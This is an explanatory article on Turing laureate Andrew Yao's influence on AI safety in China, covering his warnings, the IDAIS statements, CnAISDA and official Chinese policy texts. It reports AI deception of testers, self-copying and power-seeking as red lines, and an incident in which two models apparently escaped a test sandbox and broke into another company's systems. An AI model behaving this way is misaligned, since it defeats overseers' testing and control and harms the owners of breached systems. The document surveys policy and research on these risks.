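# Andrew Yao's influence on AI safety in China

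## Who is Andrew Yao, and what has he said about the dangers of AI?

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) is a Chinese computer scientist and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and he is the only Chinese scientist to have won it. In the 2020s he became one of the most prominent people in China to warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophes or escape human control. These warnings are part of AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems. Serious harm here mainly means large-scale misuse and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system.

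Yao was born in Shanghai in December 1946, grew up in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and earned a bachelor's degree in physics in Taipei. He moved to the United States in 1967 and earned doctorates in physics from Harvard in 1972 and in computer science from the University of Illinois in 1975. He then taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and, from 1986, Princeton. He did the research behind his Turing Award in the United States, before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. He gave up his US citizenship in 2015 and became a full member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

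### The work behind the prize

The award honoured his contributions to the theory of computation, including cryptography, the generation of numbers that look random, and communication complexity, which studies how much two parties must tell each other to compute something together. One example of his work is the millionaires' problem, a puzzle he published in 1982, in which two rich people want to know which of them is richer. Neither will reveal their wealth, and there is no third person they both trust.

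Yao's solution uses a public-key cipher, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the key's owner can unlock it. Say Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

1. Bob picks a large random number, locks it with Alice's public key, subtracts j from the result and sends her what is left.
2. Alice adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to the number she receives, and unlocks all ten results. The j-th is Bob's random number and the other nine are gibberish, but she cannot tell which is which.
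3. She divides each by a large prime and keeps the remainder. She leaves the first i remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
4. Bob looks only at the j-th entry. If it matches the remainder of his own number, Alice has at least as much as he does. If it is off by one, he is richer. He tells her which.

Alice's secret is safe only as long as Bob cannot unlock messages meant for her. Security proofs in this tradition are conditional in the same way. They cover every adversary with a realistic amount of computing time, so the designer does not have to guess which trick an attacker will try. But they assume that the underlying cipher resists every fast program, which nobody has proved.

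### His posts in China

In China Yao has spent much of his time building institutions. The oldest is the Yao Class, a highly selective undergraduate computer science programme that he founded at Tsinghua. TIME (2024) reported that his students had founded the software company Megvii and the self-driving company Pony.ai, and that Yao had set up four AI institutes across China since 2018. Since 2010 he has been dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which does research in computer science and quantum information. He is also dean of the College of AI, which Tsinghua created in 2024, and still held both posts in June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research centre that bears his given name. Researchers from both IIIS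 and the Shanghai institute have contributed to work on catastrophic risks from AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

Translations of Yao's remarks can differ because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm that a system does through accident or its own behaviour, and "security" for keeping attackers out. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports that Yao called for better "safety governance" of AI in Shanghai in July 2025. GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025) gives nearly the same remarks but uses "security governance". An official Chinese text that promises AI *anquan* may therefore concern runaway systems, hacking, data leaks or political stability,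 and only the context can show which. Yao's own meaning is even harder to determine because he is a cryptographer, and so works on security in the narrow sense.

### The warnings of 2023 to 2025

*How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces concern about advanced AI among Chinese scientists to a small group in the late 2010s, before Yao's best-known statements. Yao became prominent in the debate in the autumn of 2023. That October, he and three other scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in England, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Around the same time, as governments prepared for the AI summit at Bletchley Park, he signed a statement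 describing advanced AI as an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. The signatories called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, procedures for instant shutdown, and 30 per cent of developers' research budgets to be spent on safety.

These demands are strong, but a group drafted them, so they show what Yao was willing to endorse, not necessarily how he would have put it himself. The same is true of the paper on extreme AI risks that he co-signed in *Science* in May 2024.

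*Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports on a speech Yao gave that July at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each year in Shanghai, and attributes the claim in its title to him. Yao said that AI amplifies the risks the internet already carries, and that computing power is frightening because it can solve previously unsolvable problems. He also cited Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computation, for the idea that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. He said scientists could not handle this alone and would need help from lawyers, economists and governments. Much of the speech was about data security, with unpredictable machines as a second, more open-ended worry. TIME described him that year as vocal about more dramatic dangers, including future systems that might carry out cyberattacks by themselves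 or help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

By 2025, unpredictability had become central to what Yao said about AI's dangers. In a February keynote in Paris, he pointed to the growing number of technical safety teams in China, according to Concordia AI. In July, again at WAIC, he told Jin that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was arriving faster than expected. He said its many commercial uses would make safety more pressing, because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. That point about guarantees is the most distinctive thing he has said on the subject. He also said that several experts thought AI might become smarter than people once AGI arrived, and so hard to control.

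### Why missing guarantees worry a cryptographer

Jin gives the argument only one sentence, but examples from Yao's field help explain it. A computer scientist who designs a sorting algorithm can prove that it will correctly sort every possible list, including lists nobody has tried, and can state the largest number of steps it will need. A cryptographer who designs a cipher can prove that breaking it is at least as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. In each case, a person wrote the procedure and can reason about it line by line.

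Machine learning gives that up. Yao drew the contrast himself in a July 2026 talk, which 胡 (2026) reported for the Shanghai outlet The Paper in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*. He said that traditional computer science relied on researchers' mathematical analysis and hand-coded algorithms, while modern AI learns from data, and he attributed its astonishing power to this change. Engineers now choose a training procedure and a target, and the training sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can fully interpret. Developers can test the result on many inputs, but they have no proof of how it will behave on the others.

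Most useful things come without a proof of safety. Nobody has proved that a particular aeroplane will not crash or that a drug will not harm anyone, and societies manage those risks with testing, monitoring and liability. Nor is the absence of a proof evidence that a system is dangerous. But testing works best when failures turn up more or less at random. Cryptographers assume an opponent who looks for the one case the tests missed, and under that assumption a long run of good results is weak evidence of safety.

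Yao seems to think that AI systems could themselves be the opponent. According to a transcript on FindTube, the US senator Bernie Sanders quoted him as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The quotation is second-hand and in English, but it fits a June 2025 headline on ScienceNet, the Chinese news site that later carried the article by 胡. The headline attributed to Yao the view that deception by AI creates "existential" risk. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, its test results are weak evidence of how it will act afterwards, and a guarantee that holds in all circumstances becomes far more valuable.

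### The talks of July 2026

A year after the interview with Jin, Yao spoke on a different subject, AI's effect on careers and universities. He shared a stage at WAIC on 18 July 2026 with Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography. The headline of 王 (2026), *知名院士，发出警醒*, means roughly "eminent academician sounds the alarm" and refers to Yao's warnings on this subject. Yao predicted that AI would keep raising the standard for publishable science, and that even Tsinghua and MIT would stay at the front only if their staff and students adapted quickly to working in teams with AI.

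The next day he gave the talk that 胡 reported, "The Power of Artificial Intelligence and Its Limits". He expected a golden age for AI in scientific research over the next three to five years, and significant progress on "quantum AI" (machine learning that runs on quantum computers) within five to ten years. He gave three examples of AI's limits.

- **Computability.** However much data it has, AI is at bottom still a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer), and so cannot solve the halting problem.
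- **Encryption.** Ciphers with solid mathematical assumptions behind them, such as ElGamal, provably withstand attack by any computer system, AI included.
- **Physics.** Quantum key distribution, which uses the laws of physics to share secret keys, can in principle shut out any hacker who has only a computer.

Yao said it was essential to be clear about these boundaries when building a safe and controllable AI governance system. 香港中通社's *中國學者姚期智：量子AI將成全新認知工具* (2026) uses much the same wording on the three limits but omits the remark on governance, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

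The halting problem, one of the three limits, is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. If one did, someone could use it to write a program that checks whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite. This limit applies to AI as it does to every computer, but a model can break into a server or mislead a tester without solving the halting problem. The theorem also limits the people who check whether AI is safe. Rice's theorem, a well-known extension of it, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever behave in some specified way, including whether it will ever do harm. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs if they write them with the proof in mind, but nobody builds large AI models that way.

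The ElGamal example is closer to a real guarantee. The recipient picks a secret number x and publishes g^x, where g is a fixed element of a suitable mathematical group. The sender picks a random r and transmits g^r, along with the message multiplied by g^(xr). An eavesdropper sees g^x and g^r, and the proof shows that anyone who learned anything about the message could also tell g^(xr) apart from a random element. Cryptographers assume that no fast program, including an AI, can do this. But the assumption is unproved (a proof would also settle the open P versus NP problem), and a very capable AI might find a fast method that people have missed.

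Yao's forecast also includes quantum computers. An ordinary computer, given enough time, can compute anything a quantum computer can, so quantum AI could not solve the halting problem either. But the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve the problem on which ElGamal's security depends, and so break it. Quantum key distribution would remain secure in principle, though attackers have defeated real equipment by targeting its detectors.

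A larger gap is that the guarantees Yao described in 2026 concern cryptography that AI systems cannot break, while the guarantee he found missing in 2025 concerned how those systems behave. In the example of the two millionaires, Yao's protocol hides the figure each of them enters, but it cannot stop Bob from entering a false one. Similarly, a secure cipher protects a message from outsiders but guarantees nothing about the aims of an AI agent whose owner has given it the key.

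Yao looks more likely to have changed the subject than to have softened his tone, since he had been active on AI safety only three months earlier. Tsinghua University reported that in March 2026 he discussed AI safety at the College of AI with a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. He then attended the IDAIS meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April and signed its statement on AI-enabled attacks, which also mentions loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) gives the meeting's dates and venue.

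Political caution does not explain the July talks very well either. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Chinese experts avoid contradicting official guidelines but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. Xi Jinping himself had spoken of loss of control at this conference, as a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* observed, so the topic was open to Yao. The simplest reading is that Yao, a theorist, talked about science because he had been invited to. Still, his emphasis did change. In 2024 he called growing computing power frightening, while in July 2026 his caution was much milder: he advised young researchers to treat AI as a partner who makes mistakes and to build mechanisms for filtering them out.

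Days later, discussion in China turned to an incident that no cipher would have prevented. OpenAI had admitted that two of its models escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026) covered a forum on AI ethics held in Beijing on 25 July, after this news. They quoted the researchers Zeng Yi and Chen Xiaoping, but not Yao. Several scholars at the forum thought absolute safety was hard to achieve and that the goal should be to reduce risk as far as possible. This goal is much weaker than the kind of guarantee Yao had found missing a year earlier.

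## How is Yao connected to Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Concordia AI?

Yao has well-documented ties to Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. All three hold posts at Tsinghua, co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks and signed several of the same statements. Yao and Zhang also founded IDAIS with two Western scientists. Yao and Xue both helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Yao's connection to Concordia AI is looser. He and its chief executive, Brian Tse, have signed at least two statements and served on an international committee together, but Yao has no publicly known formal tie to the organisation.

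### Colleagues at Tsinghua

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a policy scholar who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which makes recommendations on AI governance in China and studies other countries' approaches. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it published its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" in 2021, which said that AI should always be under human control. Xue was therefore already familiar with the idea two years before Yao became prominent in the debate.

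Xue's main subject is cooperation between rival states. In an interview on Tsinghua University's website, he called the story of an AI race between the United States and China inaccurate. He said the real race was among companies, and that the two governments shared an interest in guarding against AI's risks. Euronews (2025) quoted him comparing this to nuclear safety, where no government wants an accident, even in a rival's country.

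Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In July 2024, according to Concordia AI, he listed loss of control, misuse, AI in robots and other physical machines, and existential risk from AGI as his main concerns. He recommended stricter rules for riskier systems, ways to identify AI-generated content, clear red lines and better international communication. He also wanted 10 per cent of AI research and development to go to safety.

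A fourth Tsinghua figure, Fu Ying (傅莹), is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on AI principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable.

Yao, Xue, Zhang and Fu all work at Tsinghua, but the university is large and each runs a separate unit, so their shared employer is weak evidence of a working relationship and their joint projects are better evidence.

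### The five dialogues

Yao and Zhang founded IDAIS with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Since 2024 the Safe AI Forum has organised its meetings with a different set of partners each time.

| Meeting | Organisers and hosts | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Fu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Signed | Signed | No | No |
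| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Signed | Lists differ | Signed | Signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

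The signatures for the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, a copy of the dialogues' website. Its Venice list omits Zhang, but another list includes him, and Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) names him as a participant. For London, Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang as signatories but does not mention Xue or Fu.

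Besides registration, audits and shutdown procedures, the Oxford signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. According to the full text published by CHAI, developers should devote one third of their AI research and development to safety, slightly more than the 30 per cent sometimes quoted. Governments were to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

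**Beijing.** The second meeting spelled out what the red lines might be. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
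- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Developers would have to show that their systems would stay within these limits, for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The last two options could just as easily have come from Russell, who founded CHAI, whose stated aim is "provably beneficial" AI, as from Yao, who later complained that AI lacks theoretical guarantees. The signatories also repeated the call for one third of AI research budgets. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from FAR.AI, the research organisation that then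 housed the Safe AI Forum.

The third meeting, in Venice, was about institutions that could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed an international body through which national safety authorities could agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Developers of models above certain capability thresholds would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. The signatories argued that testing gives only a rough picture of a model and cannot guarantee safety. They also wanted research into ways for states to check safety claims made by developers and other states.

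A public good benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, so each country is tempted to let others provide it. The Oxford statement, which Yao and Zhang signed but Xue did not, had already called AI safety a global public good. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", with Xue as lead drafter. Two months later the phrase was in the title of the Venice statement, which both Yao and Xue signed. By then they were clearly using the same term, but the dates do not show that Xue took it from Yao or from the dialogues.

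The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai, was about deception by AI systems and was the first co-hosted by one of Yao's own institutions, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but the signatories now said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked for thorough safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference records that Tse also signed.

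**London.** The fifth statement concentrated on what terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could do with AI. AIR (清华大学智能产业研究院) published the text on 27 May 2026. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a "legal compact" to set thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. Security teams would get early access to powerful models so they could fix weaknesses first. On biology, the signatories asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and for developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

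Yao's tie to Zhang through IDAIS goes beyond signing the same statements, since they started the dialogues together and, according to Tsinghua, were both still signing in 2026. Xue joined at the second meeting and has taken part repeatedly. Their signatures are not a reliable guide to how far each of them agrees with each demand, or to what he would propose alone. Zhang's 10 per cent proposal came less than four months after he signed the Beijing statement, which asked for at least a third. He may have picked a figure he thought Chinese companies would accept, or he may never have cared much about the exact share.

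### The *Science* paper and the international reports

Yao, Xue and Zhang also co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. It warns that advanced AI could enable large-scale misuse or lead to an irreversible loss of human control. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

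An earlier version came out in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. It already included the one-third demand, according to Carrier Management (2023). It also called on governments to make companies legally liable for harms from frontier AI that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A week later, CHAI published the first IDAIS statement, with the same spending target and several of the same names, including Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell. The two texts are better understood as products of one network than as independent endorsements of the one-third figure.

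Co-authoring a paper is normally a stronger tie than signing the same statement, because authors are responsible for an argument as well as a list of demands. The difference is small here because the paper has 25 authors, and the author list does not show whether Yao and Xue discussed a draft.

Yao and Zhang are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. The British government commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it. The 2026 edition again lists both men. Advisers comment on the work of a separate writing team, so the role shows that the organisers value the two men's judgement, but it does not make them responsible for the report's findings. Singer and colleagues note that the writing team for the 2025 edition included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

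More recently, Yao, Xue, Zhang and Tse all served on the 14-member steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Singapore held a meeting of AI safety experts on 18 and 19 May 2026, which led to the report that July. The report divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and preparing society for failures. The organisers made the last of these a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

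Serving together on the steering committee is a closer tie than appearing at the same conference, since the members put their names to one project. But they took part as individuals, and the report does not describe how they divided the work. Yao's listed affiliation was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Xue's and Zhang's was Tsinghua.

### CnAISDA

The clearest institutional link between Yao and Xue is CnAISDA. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, in November 2023. Over the next year, several Chinese groups appeared to compete to become China's version. CnAISDA was set up as a network that included many of them, so the government did not have to choose just one.

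CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Xue's I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted it. The network's founding members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation;
- two bodies linked to the industry ministry: CAICT, a research academy for information and communications technology, and CCID, a centre for industrial development.

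Tsinghua is at the centre of this network. CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are both there. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the four notable figures involved in building it. Zhang is not among them. Fu was not on the network's website but promoted it publicly, presenting it in Paris and in a newspaper article as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute.

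A document shared at the launch included a section on severe risks, which called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential dangers. But in mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English, and Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions.

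It has since become more active, mostly as a convener. In July 2025 it organised a session on development and safety at WAIC, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Yao and Xue took part. According to Concordia AI, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said there that the member institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. No official had publicly confirmed this before.

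The same session produced an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. CAICT runs the scheme, and five new signatories joined the original 17. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international dialogue, but the text did not define the frontier risks. Concordia AI judged that the companies' disclosures about their safety practices were still fairly generic.

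On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop for more than 70 participants. IIIS, I-AIIG and Fu's centre were among the co-hosts, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao opened the workshop, and Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities. Xu Wei, deputy director of IIIS, spoke about safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

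Yao's public talks that week concentrated on other subjects, but he still spoke about AI safety at the workshop. On the day he discussed careers and universities with Gilles Brassard, he told the workshop that frontier AI posed three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking as they rely on AI.

The benchmarks and evaluation methods presented at the workshop came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tsinghua's account does not mention any testing team or laboratory belonging to CnAISDA. That fits the original design, in which members do the research and the network gives them a common name abroad. The network also connects Yao and Xue through their institutions, which is firmer evidence of cooperation than their signatures on the same statements.

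### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, which Tse (谢旻希) founded, organises forums, publishes research and newsletters on AI safety in China, and advises on managing the risks of advanced models. In 2025 it worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a risk management framework for developers of general-purpose AI.

Concordia AI's documented links to Yao are mostly between individuals. Besides the Shanghai IDAIS statement, Yao and Tse both signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. The signatories warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build and the worst possible attack more destructive. They called for technical safeguards and new forms of governance. NTI lists more than 40 signatories and notes that their affiliations do not imply endorsement by their institutions. Signing the same statement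 as Tse therefore does not make Yao a partner of Concordia AI.

The Singapore steering committee is a somewhat stronger link because Yao helped to oversee a report on which Concordia AI's staff did much of the work, although Singapore organised the project. Oskar Galeev was one of the report's three lead writers, and Kwan Yee Ng worked on both the writing and the secretariat.

Concordia AI has closer working ties to Tsinghua's governance scholars than to Yao. Xue and Zhang both spoke at its forum during WAIC in July 2024, but its account of the event does not list Yao among the speakers. In July 2025, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with I-AIIG, Fu's centre and several Western institutions. Yao spoke on a main-stage panel and at CnAISDA's session at that year's WAIC. Concordia AI reported on both events but did not organise them.

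No known document lists Yao as holding a post at Concordia AI or describes a formal partnership between it and his institutes. A less public arrangement is possible, but the available evidence shows only joint signatures, a shared committee and overlapping professional circles.

Concordia AI also affects Yao's reputation abroad because it reports his views in English. Its newsletters covered his 2025 keynote in Paris and his appearances at WAIC that year. Concordia is a valuable source but not a neutral one, since it promotes AI safety in China and Yao is the most decorated Chinese scientist to support that cause. Readers who follow the Chinese debate mainly through its newsletters could easily think he is closer to the organisation, or more central to the debate, than other evidence suggests.

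## Has Yao's standing changed how China's leaders treat AI safety?

Yao's standing has probably made China's leaders more willing to listen to concerns about AI safety, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision. They honour him, and official texts now contain warnings about loss of control that resemble ones he has signed, but none of the main texts credits him. The phrase leaders repeat most often, that AI must always stay under human control, appeared in a government document in 2021, two years before his best-known warnings. Other scientists, incidents abroad and the Party's own interests could explain much of the change.

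### How prestige could become influence

Professors have more say over AI policy in China than company executives do. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), he explains that academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less able and less eager than American ones to shape public debate. He also calls Yao perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. In an interview the following month for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan said officials had definitely consulted professors from Peking and Tsinghua universities on China's AI regulations, but he gave no example of a rule that Yao had worked on.

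Yao could also have influenced policy indirectly, by making the subject respectable. Scientists who warn that machines may escape human control are less likely to sound like cranks once a Turing Award winner has said the same. Sheehan recalled that around 2022 people in China sometimes raised AI safety in private, but it hardly featured in mainstream scientific discussion. A year later some of the country's leading computer scientists were speaking about it publicly. The timing is consistent with Yao's influence, but ChatGPT, which came out in between, probably did more. Yao had mentioned the subject in talks since about 2020 without prompting a similar change, and several other senior figures spoke up in the same months of 2023 as he did.

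His reputation abroad may matter too. Bengio and another Turing Award winner, Geoffrey Hinton, were among his co-authors on the *Science* paper. Officials who want foreign scientists to take China seriously therefore have a reason to maintain good relations with him.

### His name in Washington

Senator Bernie Sanders cited Yao as an authority on AI risk in late April 2026, at a discussion he held on Capitol Hill with Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders quoted Bengio, Hinton and Yao one after another in his opening remarks. He then asked the panel whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and whether Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of existential risks.

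Tegmark replied that they were understating the danger. Zeng agreed that the danger was real and said nobody had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe. Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if governments did nothing. Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively, so Xue never said whether he thought Yao was exaggerating.

For an American audience, a Chinese laureate beside two Western ones suggests that people on both sides are worried. But nobody on the panel discussed Yao's reasoning, and the event reveals little about his influence in Beijing. Xue did not mention Yao when Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI. He described an approach in which regulators act quickly and fill the gaps later, then listed data and cybersecurity laws, the rules for generative AI, companies' voluntary commitments, and the principles that he and Zeng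 had worked on in a government expert committee.

### Xi's letter

The clearest sign of Yao's standing with the leadership is a short letter that Xi Jinping sent him on 11 June 2024. Xi praised him for turning love of country into service and for the results of 20 years of teaching and research at Tsinghua. He asked Yao to keep exploring China's own ways of training innovative people, to promote work across disciplines and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology. The Chinese text does not mention AI or *anquan* ("safety" or "security").

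The omission is noticeable because Yao had signed the Beijing red lines three months earlier and co-written the *Science* paper the month before. But Xi was answering a letter from Yao, who does not seem to have raised the subject. According to Xinhua (2024), Yao had written about training talent, scientific innovation, and his determination to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". *President's reply seen as great honor for academic* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Yao responded to Xi's reply by promising to do more of the same work.

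The exchange is therefore good evidence that Yao can reach Xi and that Xi values him as an educator and a returned scientist. It does not show what Xi thinks of Yao's warnings about AI. In the published accounts, Yao does not mention AI risk, but that may have been ordinary courtesy in a letter marking an anniversary.

### Official texts and Yao's statements in order

A better test is whether official language moved closer to Yao's views after he spoke. The descriptions of the first two safety frameworks below come from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

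| Date | Official text or event | Relevant content | What Yao had recently done |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control | Spoken publicly on AI safety; his main joint statements came later that month |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | China should set up a system to oversee AI safety | Signed the red lines, co-written the *Science* paper, spoken at WAIC |
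| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | The same |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | AI needs monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Given a keynote in Paris |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Signed the Shanghai statement on deception |
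| July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | Measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology | Signed the London statement |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Covers loss of control | Spoken about loss of control at a closed workshop |
| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Frontier models show signs of escaping human constraint | The same |

Xi launched the 2023 initiative on 18 October, shortly before the first version of the extreme-risks paper and the first IDAIS statement came out. As Sheehan points out, the initiative's line on human control echoes the 2021 ethical norms from Xue's committee. If a Tsinghua professor influenced that line, it was more likely Xue than Yao. In July 2026, a Xinhua commentary on Xi's WAIC speech presented the initiative as part of the background to his call for safe and controllable AI.

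The Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee sets economic and social policy for several years. Its decision devoted only one clause to overseeing AI safety, but the drafters put it in a passage on public safety, beside food, drugs and biosecurity. Sheehan concluded that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public rather than politically sensitive content, which the decision covers elsewhere. The follow-up texts were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models.

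Yao's WAIC speech probably came too late to influence the plenum's decision. He gave it about two weeks before the plenum, and the Party had begun drafting the decision in late 2023. The red lines are a more plausible influence because the scientists presented them to senior officials in March, during the drafting. No public record shows what those officials did with them.

The red lines on self-copying and gaining power overlap substantially with the framework issued six months later, in September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework says that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek external power. This overlap is the best textual evidence that the dialogues influenced policy, but self-copying and power-seeking were both common ideas in the international literature by then.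 Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Fu Ying had also signed the red lines, so even a proven link would not show that Yao in particular made the difference.

The first two versions of the framework already covered loss of control, so Framework 3.0, the 2026 edition, continued an existing policy. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) instead describes loss of control as an addition to Framework 3.0.

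In his WAIC speech, Xi said AI should be a "trusted tool" of humanity and urged countries to develop laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not name any scientist. Safety was the second of his four points, after openness and innovation, and in the same passage he opposed countries stretching the idea of national security in AI.

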